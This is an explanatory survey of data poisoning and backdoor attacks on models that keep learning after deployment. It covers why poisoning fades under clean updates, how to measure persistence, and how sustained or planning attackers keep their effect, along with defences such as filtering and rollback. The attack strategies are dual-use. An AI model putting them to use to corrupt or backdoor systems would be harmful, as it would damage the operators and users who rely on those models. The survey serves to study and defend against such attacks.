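# Why poisoning attacks on continuously updated models fade, and when they last

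## How a model that keeps learning can be poisoned

A data poisoning attack tries to change how a machine-learning model behaves by tampering with the data it learns from. Most research assumes that the model trains only once, on a fixed dataset, which makes the damage permanent. But the operators of many deployed models keep feeding them new data, and the honest data that arrive after an attack tend to gradually reduce its effect. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) gives as examples models that learn from text their users write, e-commerce systems, and federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model without pooling their data. In 2018, Wang and Chaudhuri's *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* still described attacks in this setting as "not well understood".

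A continuously updated model is one whose parameters or stored state keep changing as new data arrive after deployment. For example, an online shop's recommender scores every product for a given customer and search, then shows the products with the highest scores. The shop updates it each night with that day's clicks and purchases, because tastes, prices and the product range all change. A change over time in the kind of data a model receives is called a distribution shift, and it can make a model much less accurate if the model isn't updated. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) rotated images of handwritten digits by a further 4 degrees at each step without updating the classifier. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 46% after 15 steps.

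### Parameters, state and three ways of updating

Parameters are the weights a model has learned. State is stored information, such as a memory vector, that changes while the weights stay fixed. In the shop's recommender, the parameters hold general patterns (people who buy teapots tend to buy tea), and the state is a short list of numbers for each customer that summarises their recent activity.

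Some models take one gradient step per example. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) write the update as θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ), where θₜ is the model's parameters at time t and zₜ is the item that arrives then. A common choice of f is θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ). The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on that item, the gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and η sets how far the parameters move in the opposite direction. If a shop's model learned this way, each purchase would change the parameters once and then not be used again.

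Periodic retraining collects data first and updates the model in batches, as the shop does every night. Li and colleagues define the model after each update as a function of all the data and all the earlier models up to that point, which covers both fine-tuning and retraining from scratch. With fine-tuning, the shop starts from last night's weights and trains them further on today's data alone. If it instead retrained from scratch on its whole archive, a fake purchase from March would still be in the training set in June. The model would learn it again every night, although its share of the data would shrink as the archive grew. One poisoned day makes up a tenth of a ten-day archive and a hundredth of a hundred-day one. How fast an attack fades therefore depends partly on whether the operator keeps old data.

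Stored state can change without training. When a customer buys a tent at noon, the recommender updates that customer's vector immediately, but the weights don't change until the nightly training run. Temporal graph neural networks, which make predictions about a growing web of nodes and links, also update stored state this way. *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory vector for each node, which the model updates with every new link. This matters for recovery because a shop that reloads last week's weights after an attack has cleaned its parameters, but its customer vectors may still be corrupt.

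### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

The standard terminology separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning in the training stage. An evasion attack comes later and alters a single test input so that a trained model misjudges it. For example, a seller of kettles carries out an evasion attack by wording a listing so that the recommender overrates it. The model doesn't change, and the effect disappears with the listing. If the seller instead creates fake accounts that buy the kettle together with tea, the recommender learns a false association at the next nightly update and starts recommending the kettle to customers who have no connection to the fake accounts.

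The boundary between evasion and poisoning is less firm for a model that keeps learning. Clicks on the doctored listing go into that night's update, so evasion in the afternoon can become poisoning by morning. If the model stores state, this can happen in seconds. A definition that relies on a separate training stage fits such systems badly, and a somewhat wider one works better. A poisoning attack is tampering with the data a model learns from or stores, so that its later behaviour changes.

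Poisoning attacks can have different goals. Zhang and colleagues express the goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to keep low, and their examples include moving the parameters towards a chosen target, moving them away from a good model, and planting a backdoor. Attacks that reduce a model's general accuracy tend to be noticed because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, operators can usually see the damage in their ordinary performance figures.

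A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The taxonomy traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack that added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class the attacker chose. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. In the shop, the trigger might be an odd phrase in a product description that sends any product carrying it to the top of the list, while all other rankings look normal. The attacker has to present the trigger later, possibly weeks after planting the behaviour, and a backdoor that has faded by then is useless. This helps explain why so much research on persistence concerns backdoors.

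### Two obstacles to a lasting effect

Noise decay is the shrinking of an attack's effect on a model's parameters or state as the model mixes in later clean updates. It can happen without anyone detecting the attack. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), a paper on federated learning, explains it with a single weight. The attacker moves the weight to a new value and leaves. If the model's legitimate task also depends on that weight, honest updates have another chance to push it back in every later round, so the change is less and less likely to survive. But if honest data never disturb the weight, it stays where the attacker put it.

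The other obstacle is missing future knowledge, meaning that the attacker must act without knowing what inputs will arrive later. Our kettle seller cannot know whether the shop will list a better kettle on Thursday, whether a heatwave will reduce demand for hot drinks, or who will register as a customer next month. The model also keeps changing. *Attacks on Online Learners* describes an attacker who must predict both the future data and the future states of the model, including the effects of the attacker's own earlier changes.

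These problems are separate, but they compound each other. Honest purchases could weaken a false association even if the seller had foreseen all of them, and a badly aimed attack would miss even if the model forgot nothing. A seller who knew the future could target products that no honest customer would buy for months, and the false association would fade slowly there. Without that knowledge, the seller can only guess which products those might be.

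In 2025, Dai and colleagues named two problems that attackers face when poisoning temporal graph networks. The poison's effect fades ("Noise Decaying"), and the attacker can't see future data ("Knowledge Missing"). Earlier work had studied each problem separately. Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied how to act without seeing future data. *Neurotoxin*, the image experiments by Li and colleagues, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) all examine fading. The last of these attributes the weakness of existing backdoors to the parameter changes that come with learning new data.

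### Three attackers

How much either obstacle matters depends on how long the attacker stays and what the attacker knows.

In a one-shot attack, the attacker acts once or over a short period, then stops. In the two versions Li and colleagues consider, the attacker poisons either the data for the initial model before deployment or the data for one later update. The shortest attacks in *Neurotoxin* last 40 rounds of training, in runs of between 500 and 2,200 rounds, but they count as one-shot here because Zhang and colleagues measure what happens after the attacker stops.

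In a sustained attack, the attacker keeps injecting or altering data. For example, *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a strong attacker who knows the model's update rule and starting parameters. This attacker sees each item before it reaches the model, can replace it subject to a penalty that grows with the size of the change, and can observe the effect before deciding what to do next.

The clairvoyant attacker is an idealisation who knows the whole future data stream. Researchers use it as an upper bound, because the gap between it and a realistic attacker with the same powers measures how much the realistic attacker loses by not knowing the future. Knowing the future does not prevent noise decay, though. In the version that Zhang and colleagues define, the clairvoyant attacker still acts at every step and is still penalised for every change.

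In the shop example, a one-shot attacker submits fake purchases on Monday and then loses access, perhaps because the shop has closed the fake accounts. From Tuesday on, every honest order for tea without a kettle weakens the false association, and the attacker can't submit more fake purchases to restore it. Thursday's better kettle is an equally serious problem, because the fake purchases didn't take it into account and the attacker can't add new ones that do.

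A sustained attacker checks the rankings on Friday, sees that the kettle has slipped, and adds more fake purchases, which can now take account of the better kettle on sale. The attacker still can't predict what will happen on Saturday, but a wrong guess now means losing a day or so of effect rather than the whole attack. This approach requires continued access, and each new batch of fake orders gives the shop another chance to notice. For federated learning, Vassilev and colleagues report that models forget most backdoors unless the compromised devices regularly take part in training.

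### Measuring persistence

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, these inputs contain the trigger. According to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), earlier work typically measured this rate right after the attack, but a single measurement at that point does not show whether the attack lasts. It is more useful to measure the rate after k clean updates, for increasing k.

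An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose the seller's fake purchases add 3.9 points to the kettle's score in searches for tea, and the attack succeeds when the kettle ranks first. Without the attack, the kettle trails the winning product by between 1 and 4 points, with the gaps spread evenly over that range. Each clean nightly update removes 5% of the remaining boost.

| Day | Clean updates since the attack | Remaining boost (points) | Attack success rate |
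|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.90 | 97% |
| 5 | 4 | 3.18 | 73% |
| 9 | 8 | 2.59 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.46 | 49% |
| 20 | 19 | 1.47 | 16% |
| 30 | 29 | 0.88 | 0% |

This attack almost always works on day one but never works by day thirty. Almost a quarter of the boost is still in the parameters by then, but that is too little to close even the smallest gap. A success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean, and an attacker who returned would already have part of the boost in place.

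In the same example, a sustained attacker can hold the success rate at 97% by replacing only what each night removes, about 0.2 points, or a twentieth of the original boost. An attacker's lack of knowledge about the future can also lower the success rate without any extra decay. Suppose that on day 5 the shop introduces a product that beats the kettle by more than 4 points in half of all searches for tea, whatever the earlier gap was. The success rate drops from 73% to about 36% overnight, although the boost that day is 3.18 points with or without the new product.

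Lifespan summarizes such a curve as the number of updates after the attacker's last action during which the attack success rate stays above a set threshold. The kettle attack has a lifespan of 8 updates with a threshold of 50% and 15 with a threshold of 25%, so a lifespan means little without its threshold. The term comes from *Neurotoxin*, where Zhang and colleagues use 50% and start counting when the attacker is no longer present. The success rate of their baseline attack on a next-word predictor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached 0% after 24. Li and colleagues call essentially the same measure survivability and also use 50%. They tracked each backdoor for 14 updates, so a score of 14 means the backdoor lasted at least that long.

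Comparing lifespans across studies takes some care even when the thresholds match. An update may be one gradient step, one federated round or a night of training on thousands of purchases, so a lifespan of 11 updates in one system may be shorter in calendar time than a lifespan of 2 in another. The studies also use different test inputs. *Neurotoxin* scores the model on the attacker's own poisoned dataset, which mostly measures noise decay. Li and colleagues let their test images drift along with the training images, so their lifespans also partly reflect the attacker's not having known what later images would look like.

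## A linear learner: how fast one poisoned example fades

In the kettle example, each night of clean data removed 5% of the remaining boost. For a learner with a single parameter, such a percentage follows directly from the update rule. Suppose the shop keeps one number w, its estimate of how many kettles it sells on a typical day, and corrects it every evening with that day's count z(t):

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(w(t) − z(t))

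This is a gradient step on the loss ½(w − z)². It moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the newest count.

Now compare two runs. In the clean run every count is honest. In the poisoned run an attacker adds δ fake sales to the count on one day, and all other days are the same. That evening the two estimates differ by ηδ. From then on both runs receive the same counts, so z cancels when one update is subtracted from the other:

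gap(t+1) = (1 − η) · gap(t)

After k clean updates, the gap is ηδ(1 − η)ᵏ. With η = 0.05, it halves about every 13.5 updates (ln 0.5 / ln 0.95), and 7.7% of it remains after 50. Because the counts cancel, the rate of decay doesn't depend on the honest data, so even a clairvoyant attacker couldn't find a moment when the gap would shrink more slowly.

A larger learning rate η makes the first shift from a one-shot attack bigger but also makes it fade faster. The gaps on all later days add up to δ whatever η is. Suppose the attacker adds 100 fake sales and needs the estimate to be off by at least 1. With η = 0.5, the shift starts at 50 and stays large enough for 5 clean updates. With η = 0.05, it starts at 5 and stays large enough for 31. With η = 0.005, it starts at 0.5, so the attack never works.

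### Learners that keep every example

A learner that weights all its data equally uses a shrinking step, η = 1/t, which makes w the plain average of the first t counts. A poisoned example that arrives as item s shifts this average by δ/s. By item t, the decay factors have multiplied to s/t and the shift is δ/t, so it halves only when the stream doubles in length.

| Clean updates since the attack | Shift left with η = 0.05 | Shift left with η = 1/t, attack at item 100 |
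|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 49% | 88% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 300 | almost 0% | 25% |

The averaging learner does start from a smaller shift, δ/100 against δ/20. From the 38th clean update on, it carries the larger one.

The comparison changes when the attacker keeps adding poisoned examples. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses both kinds of learner under such an attack. The learner is a detector for suspicious web requests. It treats each request as a point in space, stores the mean of past requests, and flags any request further than a fixed radius from that mean. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular malicious request, and adds points that the detector still accepts but that pull the mean towards that request. The attacker can see the detector's state at all times but can't change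 existing data.

If the detector starts with n clean points and keeps everything, i attack points move the mean by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Each new point moves the mean less than the one before, so the number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance, as Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006. If the detector instead uses a constant step of 1/n, so that its mean reflects roughly the last n points, i attack points move the mean by i/n radii. With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes at least 19,000 points against the detector that keeps everything and 3,000 against the constant-step detector.

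So the learner that recovers faster from a single poisoned point is also easier to move with repeated poisoning. A constant step size always gives the newest data the same weight, and that data may come from the attacker. Keeping all past data isn't a practical solution, because Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector that never discards data can no longer adjust to legitimate changes in traffic.

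The attack advances linearly whether the detector discards its oldest point or a random one. In simulations with 100 stored points, it also advanced linearly when the detector discarded the nearest neighbour of each new point, even though this rule preserves variety in the stored data, and it advanced faster in higher dimensions. On real web traffic, an attacker of this detector had to overwrite a number of points equal to at most 35% of the initial training set to get any of 20 exploits accepted.

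Honest traffic is a much better protection. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of all points and the detector uses the constant step. Each attack point pushes the mean forward by 1/n radii, and each honest point pulls it back by 1/n of its current displacement D. These balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. The window size n affects how quickly the attacker approaches this limit but not the limit. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the mean by at most 0.053 radii. Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 exploits was used. In their simulation of one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

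This limit assumes that honest traffic doesn't drift and that the detector learns from all of it. But a displaced detector starts to reject honest points, so they pull it back less. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator reload a safe state and temporarily stop updates if the false-alarm rate passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, the bound for an attacker with 5% of the traffic rises only to 0.058 radii. If the attacker leaves, noise decay halves the remaining displacement about every 693 honest points at n = 1,000.

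### Directions that new data leave alone

Most models have many parameters, and new data don't pull equally on all of them. For a quadratic loss, the gap between a poisoned and a clean run follows

gap(t+1) = (I − ηH) · gap(t)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The curvature λ in a given direction measures how sharply the loss bends as the parameters move that way. Along each of the principal directions of H, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per update. The kettle counter has λ = 1, which gives the factor 1 − η again.

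In a linear model with squared loss, λ is the average squared size of the honest inputs along the direction in question. Suppose the shop's model has one weight for each yes-or-no feature of a product. Ignoring overlap between features, λ is 1 for a feature that every honest example has, 0.01 for one that appears in a hundredth of them, and 0 for one that never appears. With η = 0.1, the differences are enormous:

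| Curvature λ | Factor per update | Shift left after 100 updates | Half-life in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.003% | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 90% | 693 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | never halves |

New data erase the effect of a poisoned example only on the weights they constrain, so a backdoor can outlast an attack on general accuracy. If no honest seller uses the odd trigger phrase, no honest example corrects its weight. *Neurotoxin* gives the example of a weight that honest data never disturb, which corresponds to λ = 0.

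Weight decay changes this by adding a penalty of (c/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero at every update. The factor becomes 1 − η(λ + c). With c = 0.01 and η = 0.1, even a shift in a completely flat direction shrinks by 0.1% per update, so about 90% of it is left after 100 updates and 37% after 1,000. The drawback is that what the shop's model has learned from rare but honest data, such as sales of a product that sells twice a year, fades at nearly the same rate.

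Neural networks have no such guarantee because their losses aren't convex, so the curvature λ can be negative. When it is, clean updates push the two runs further apart. With η = 0.1 and λ = −0.01, the gap grows by about 10% over 100 updates. Weight decay prevents this only if c is larger than the magnitude of the most negative λ. The curvature also changes as the parameters move, so a direction that is flat today may be sharply curved after next month's data. The factor 1 − ηλ still describes one small step, but raising it to the hundredth power no longer reliably predicts the gap after 100 updates.

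### A bound from privacy research

For convex learners, research on differential privacy gives a bound on one example's effect that holds even in the flat directions. This field studies how much one person's record can affect the result of a computation. If swapping the record for any other barely changes the trained model, an observer learns little about the person, and a poisoner who controls the record has little influence on the model.

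Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, studied a learner that takes one gradient step per record and adds random Gaussian noise to every step. They measured a record's influence by the Rényi divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the t-th of n records, the divergence of order α between the two possible final models is at most

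2αL² / (σ²(n + 1 − t))

where L is the largest possible size of a gradient and σ is the scale of the noise. The first record in the stream therefore has a bound n times smaller than the last one.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then implies that one poisoned record can change the probability of any outcome, such as the kettle ranking first, by at most L/(σ√(n + 1 − t)). If the noise is on the same scale as the largest gradient, this limit is 10 percentage points after 99 further updates and 1 point after 9,999. The limits for several poisoned records add up, so a hundred records could still matter after 9,999 updates.

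The proof uses the fact that a gradient step on a convex loss never moves two runs further apart, provided that η is at most 2/β, where β is the greatest curvature. It also uses the fresh noise added at every update. In flat directions the step doesn't bring the runs closer either, but the accumulating noise makes a shift of fixed size harder and harder to detect. Feldman and colleagues show that flat directions are the worst case, which explains why their bound falls only as 1/k after k updates while the gap in the kettle counter falls exponentially. Noise can hide a shift without removing it, so the poisoned model may still be off by the full amount when averaged over many runs.

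The theorem assumes that the loss is convex with bounded gradients and curvature, that noise is added at every step, and that outsiders see only the final model. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a 2022 follow-up, extends the technique to updates that are themselves random, as when a learner picks its examples at random.

Hiding the intermediate models makes little difference against a one-shot attacker, who adds no more data after seeing them. A sustained attacker can observe each model and choose the next input based on it. Comparing two fixed datasets doesn't account for this. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) computes certified bounds for such adaptive attackers, starting with mean estimation and binary classification.

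### Where in the stream an attack does most damage

If the effect of early examples fades, an attacker who cares only about the final model should poison late examples. Wang and Chaudhuri tested when this holds. Their learner is a logistic regression, a linear model that gives a probability for each of two classes, trained by online gradient descent with one step per example. Their clairvoyant attacker can alter at most K examples in the stream, keeping their feature values within a fixed range. In the semi-online setting, the attacker wants the final classifier to make errors. In the fully-online setting, the attacker wants as many errors as possible from all the classifiers along the way.

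To choose which examples to alter, Wang and Chaudhuri calculate how strongly the final classifier responds to a change in each one. The chain rule gives this response as a product, with one factor for every later example s:

(1 − cηₛ)I − ηₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ) xₛxₛᵀ

Here xₛ is the example's feature vector, pₛ is the probability that the classifier assigns to its correct label, and c is the weight decay. This is the matrix form of 1 − η(λ + c), with the curvature coming from a single example. Apart from weight decay, each example shrinks the attacker's change only along its own feature vector. The amount of shrinkage depends on pₛ(1 − pₛ), which is 0.25 when pₛ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when pₛ is 0.99. Honest examples that the classifier already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore remove very little poison, at least until the poison lowers that confidence.

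The experiments used synthetic points in two dimensions, handwritten digits, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam emails. Each stream had 400 examples. The classifier had already trained on separate clean data, and it stayed above 90% accuracy if nobody attacked. Wang and Chaudhuri compared a constant learning rate with a slow decay, η₀/√t, and a fast decay, η₀/(ct), where c = 0.4. The steps in this table are for the three datasets other than spam, and the fourth column follows from these settings if weight decay is the only source of fading:

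| Learning rate | First step | Last step | First example's shift left at the end | Where semi-online attacks concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005 | 0.005 | 45% | End |
| Slow decay | 0.1 | 0.005 | 22% | End |
| Fast decay | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 57% | Start |

With a constant learning rate, all examples start with the same weight and the latest have had the least time to fade, so attacks work best at the end. When the learning rate decays quickly, the first step is 400 times as large as the last, and more than half of its effect survives. When the rate decays slowly, the first and last examples are closer in influence. Weight decay alone would leave the first with over four times the influence of the last, so the honest examples presumably erased much of what weight decay left.

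In the fully-online setting, the attacks shifted towards the start of the stream or, in some cases, spread across it. An early change affects more of the classifiers that count towards the attacker's total.

All the attacks that Wang and Chaudhuri designed worked better against fast decay than against the other two schedules. They suspect that fast decay makes the classifier depend too heavily on a few early examples. They recommend methods that avoid this, such as averaging recent classifiers, though they didn't test this. The semi-online setting was also easier to attack than the fully-online one. However, the attackers had generous budgets. In the analysis of positions, the attacker using one of the attacks could alter 10% of the stream for the two image datasets, 20% for spam and 40% for the synthetic points.

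The weakness of fast step-size decay seems to contradict Kloft and Laskov, who found the 1/t learner harder to move. The results differ because the first steps differ in size. Their detector has already averaged n clean points when the attack begins, so an attack point gets a weight of only about 1/n. The classifier also begins with clean training, but its step size then restarts from a high value, so the first few examples can overwrite much of its earlier training. A shrinking step size protects a model against late poison but preserves early poison. Defenders of image classifiers also use the effect of step size when they choose learning-rate schedules to erase backdoors.

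### Easy tasks recover faster

How quickly clean data repairs a model also depends on the task. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) prove this with two artificial tasks in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. In both, the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, each input vector has length at most 1, and the learning rate η is 1.

In the easy task, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every clean example contains all there is to learn. If a poisoned example turns the model's only weight negative, the next clean example pushes it back to zero or above. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

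The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them. The attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples with probability above 99%. One poisoned example can push all 10,000 weights slightly in the wrong direction, while a clean example corrects only one weight. The curvature along each feature is at most 0.25/10,000, so a shift in that feature's weight takes at least 27,700 clean examples to halve on average.

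Wang and colleagues also examined four defences that discard suspicious examples before the model learns from them. The weakest only limits the length of the input. An attacker who can add enough examples can always get past it and bring the model close to a chosen target, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Other defences can make the target unreachable however many examples the attacker adds, because they let through only examples that push the model sideways or away from the target.

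The Slab defence did best. It draws a line through the average examples of the two classes and rejects any example that lies too far from its class's average along that line. On real data it could block the attacks even with a threshold loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The defender needs some clean data to set it up, and the analysis assumes that the attacker can't tamper with that data.

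In other experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and didn't know the future data. The model made the fewest errors on breast cancer records with 9 features, where clean examples quickly undid the damage. It made the most errors on film reviews with 100 features, where weak defences let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Images with 784 features fell in between, so the number of features alone doesn't determine how hard recovery is. Wang and colleagues attribute the image result to the images' regular structure.

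Error rates were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. The strictest filters rarely did best because they discard more of the clean data that would have repaired the model.

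## What an attacker loses by not knowing the future data

For the kettle counter, knowing the future data doesn't help an attacker slow the decay of a fake sale, because the honest counts cancel out. But an attacker usually cares about where the model ends up, which depends on the honest data still to come. Comparisons with a clairvoyant attacker, who knows that data in advance, show how much less an ordinary attacker achieves.

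### Planning against simulated futures

In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang and colleagues treat poisoning as a control problem, like steering a boat in unpredictable wind. Their attacker, who sees each item before the model does and can alter it, pays a cost at every step:

g(t) = λ · (model's distance from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration)

The weight λ sets how much the goal matters. The attacker tries to minimize the expected total of γᵗ · g(t) over all future steps, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of the same cost now.

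The attacker can't calculate this expected total without knowing which items are likely to arrive. Zhang and colleagues assume that every item is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which the attacker can estimate from the items seen so far. At each step the attacker samples a possible future from that estimate, works out the best series of alterations for it, and makes only the first one, then plans again when the next real item arrives. Engineers call this method model predictive control. Attackers of federated learning similarly simulate other participants' updates, and attackers of temporal graph networks simulate a node's future neighbours.

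Zhang and colleagues first tested this on a learner that sorts points on a line into two clusters and keeps a centre for each. The honest points scatter around −1 and +1, the centres start at −2 and +2, and the attacker wants them at −3 and +3. After 500 steps the total costs were:

| Attacker | Total discounted cost | Share of the clairvoyant attacker's saving |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 | 0% |
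| Greedy | 3,372 | 11% |
| Planning at every step | 1,265 | 99.6% |
| Policy learned before the attack | 1,267 | 99.5% |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 | 100% |

The planning attacker did less than 1% worse when it did not know the future data. The greedy attacker, which does not plan, did far worse. It minimises only the cost of the current step, so it has no reason to make a large alteration that would reduce later costs. The planning attacker makes large alterations at the start, which move the centres quickly, and then needs only small ones to hold them in place.

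The pattern was similar on ten streams of real data, including banknote measurements, medical records and handwritten digits. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one on all seven streams where it could plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three, a limit on computing time meant it could plan only 20 steps ahead, and it did worse than the policy learned in advance.

These conditions favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues supplied 1,000 honest items before each real-data attack began, and they built each stream by drawing repeatedly from a fixed dataset. If the dataset had 200 items, 1,000 draws would miss about one on average. The attacker wouldn't know the order of future items but would already have seen nearly every item that could arrive.

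### A bound on the loss from a wrong estimate

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what a wrong estimate can cost. Let ε be the difference between the estimated and true probabilities, added up over all possible items. Compared with an attacker who knows the true distribution, the realistic attacker's total cost is higher by at most

γ · Cₘₐₓ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where Cₘₐₓ is the largest possible cost of a single step. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice for a reason. A wrong estimate makes the attacker misjudge the total cost that will follow the next step, which can be as large as Cₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). The attacker can then repeat this mistake over an effective horizon of another 1/(1 − γ) steps.

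No attacker's total cost can exceed Cₘₐₓ/(1 − γ) in any case, so the bound is useful only when it is well below that. For Cₘₐₓ = 1:

| Discount γ | Largest possible total cost | Bound for ε = 0.1 | Bound for ε = 0.01 | Bound for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 990 | 99 | 9.9 |

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of up to 9 on a scale of 10, so it is almost uninformative. Yet ε = 0.1 is already a fairly good estimate, equivalent to assigning 5% of the shop's purchases to the wrong products. Reducing ε to 0.01 makes the bound useful when γ = 0.9, but not at the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments.

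Guaranteeing such accuracy also takes a lot of data. For a stream with 100 distinct items, the sample-size version of the theorem requires about 1.5 million observations to guarantee ε ≤ 0.01 with 95% confidence. With 1,000 observations, it guarantees only ε ≤ 0.38. The planning attacker came close to the clairvoyant one with far less data than the theorem requires, so the bound predicts typical losses poorly.

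The theorem assumes that the update rule is deterministic, that the attacker knows it, and that the attacker finds the best plan for the estimated distribution. Above all, it assumes that the distribution doesn't change. If 5% of next month's purchases are of products that the shop doesn't yet sell, ε is at least 0.1, however many past purchases the attacker has recorded. The bound also leaves out the value of knowing the exact order of future items, because the comparison is with an attacker who knows only their probabilities.

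### A teacher, a student and an attacker

In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti derive exact results for an attacker who alters labels and leaves the inputs alone. Their "teacher" is the rule that produces the correct labels, and their "student" is the model that learns from them. The attacker wants the student to learn a different rule, the target, and mixes the two kinds of label:

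altered label = (1 − a) · correct label + a · target label

The attacker chooses a value a for each batch. Part of its penalty grows with a², weighted by C, and the rest grows with the squared gap between the student's predictions and the target's. The student's relative distance d is 0 when its predictions match the teacher's and 1 when they match the target's.

For a linear student with D input features and very large batches, the update rule reduces to

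d(t+1) = (1 − η/D) · d(t) + (η/D) · a

If the attacker uses the same a at every step, d settles at a. The attacker's objective per step is then proportional to C·a² + (1 − a)², which is lowest at a = 1/(C + 1). The student therefore ends up halfway from teacher to target when C = 1, and a quarter of the way when C = 3.

If the target reverses every label, the student's weights are (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. The student therefore classifies everything correctly below the halfway point, d = 0.5, and everything incorrectly above it. Accuracy drops from 100% to 0% as C falls below 1, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would get no earlier warning.

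For smaller batches, Margiotta and colleagues analyse a greedy attacker who looks one step ahead. With P examples per batch and normally distributed inputs, the average student settles at

d = 1 / ((P/(P + 2)) · C + 1)

For C = 1, this gives 0.75 with one example per batch and 0.55 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as batches grow. Small batches help the attacker, who can reserve large alterations for the examples where they move the student furthest. In a larger batch, the attacker must use the same a for every example. An attacker who can choose a separate a for each example reaches 0.75 at any batch size.

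Limited access has the opposite effect. If the attacker has access to only a share ρ of the examples in a large batch, the effective value of C rises to C/ρ. When C = 1, an attacker with access to a tenth of the labels moves the student only about 9% of the way to the target.

Margiotta and colleagues tested the attack on four models that classify real images. A logistic regression and LeNet, a small neural network, classified handwritten ones and sevens from the MNIST dataset. Two larger pretrained networks, which kept updating only their last layer, classified cats and dogs from CIFAR10. In all four, accuracy collapsed beyond a critical attack strength, and smaller batches made the attack more effective. The LeNet results come from single runs.

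### Why some greedy attacks match clairvoyant ones

On synthetic data with one example per batch, the greedy attacker moved a linear student along almost the same path as the clairvoyant attacker. It did only slightly worse on the attack objective, both with the linear student and with a perceptron, a model with a single nonlinear unit. Margiotta and colleagues couldn't compute the clairvoyant attack for a two-layer network, and they used only greedy attacks in their image tests.

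The greedy attacker that Zhang and colleagues tested achieved little more than no attack at all. This seems to contradict the teacher-student result, but the attacker in that analysis, unlike theirs, multiplies the next step's cost by a weight that stands in for all later steps. For a linear student, the best weight is D/η, roughly the number of updates over which the student forgets. The weight was 50 in the experiments, so the attacker valued a shift in the student as if it would last 50 steps. The attacker sets this weight beforehand by running simulations on data collected while the student is still learning from clean labels.

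The calibration replaces most of the planning, but it relies on future data resembling past data. The clairvoyant attacker, which knows the future data, also keeps a small advantage because it can save its largest alterations for when they will have the most effect. The greedy attacker's alterations are usually larger than the clairvoyant attacker's, except when the clairvoyant attacker makes a very large one.

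### What changes when the attacker stops

All these attackers are sustained: they see the current model at every step and can correct a wrong guess at the next step. A one-shot attacker has no later step in which to correct a mistake, so the finding that attackers do nearly as well without knowing the future data doesn't apply to it.

The update rule for d shows how quickly the effect disappears. After the attacker leaves, a = 0 and d shrinks by a factor of 1 − η/D per clean update. In the synthetic experiments that factor was 0.98, so d would halve about every 34 updates. An attack that reverses all labels fails even sooner, because it works only while d is above 0.5. In the large-batch case, the formula gives these recovery times:

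| Price of alterations C | Distance d when the attacker leaves | Clean updates until accuracy recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 24 |
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 35 |

At C = 0.9 the student gets every label wrong during the attack but recovers fully within three clean updates. To delay this recovery, an attacker who planned to stop could first push the student past the target. The synthetic experiments allowed values of a up to 3, but even a student at d = 3 would recover after 89 clean updates.

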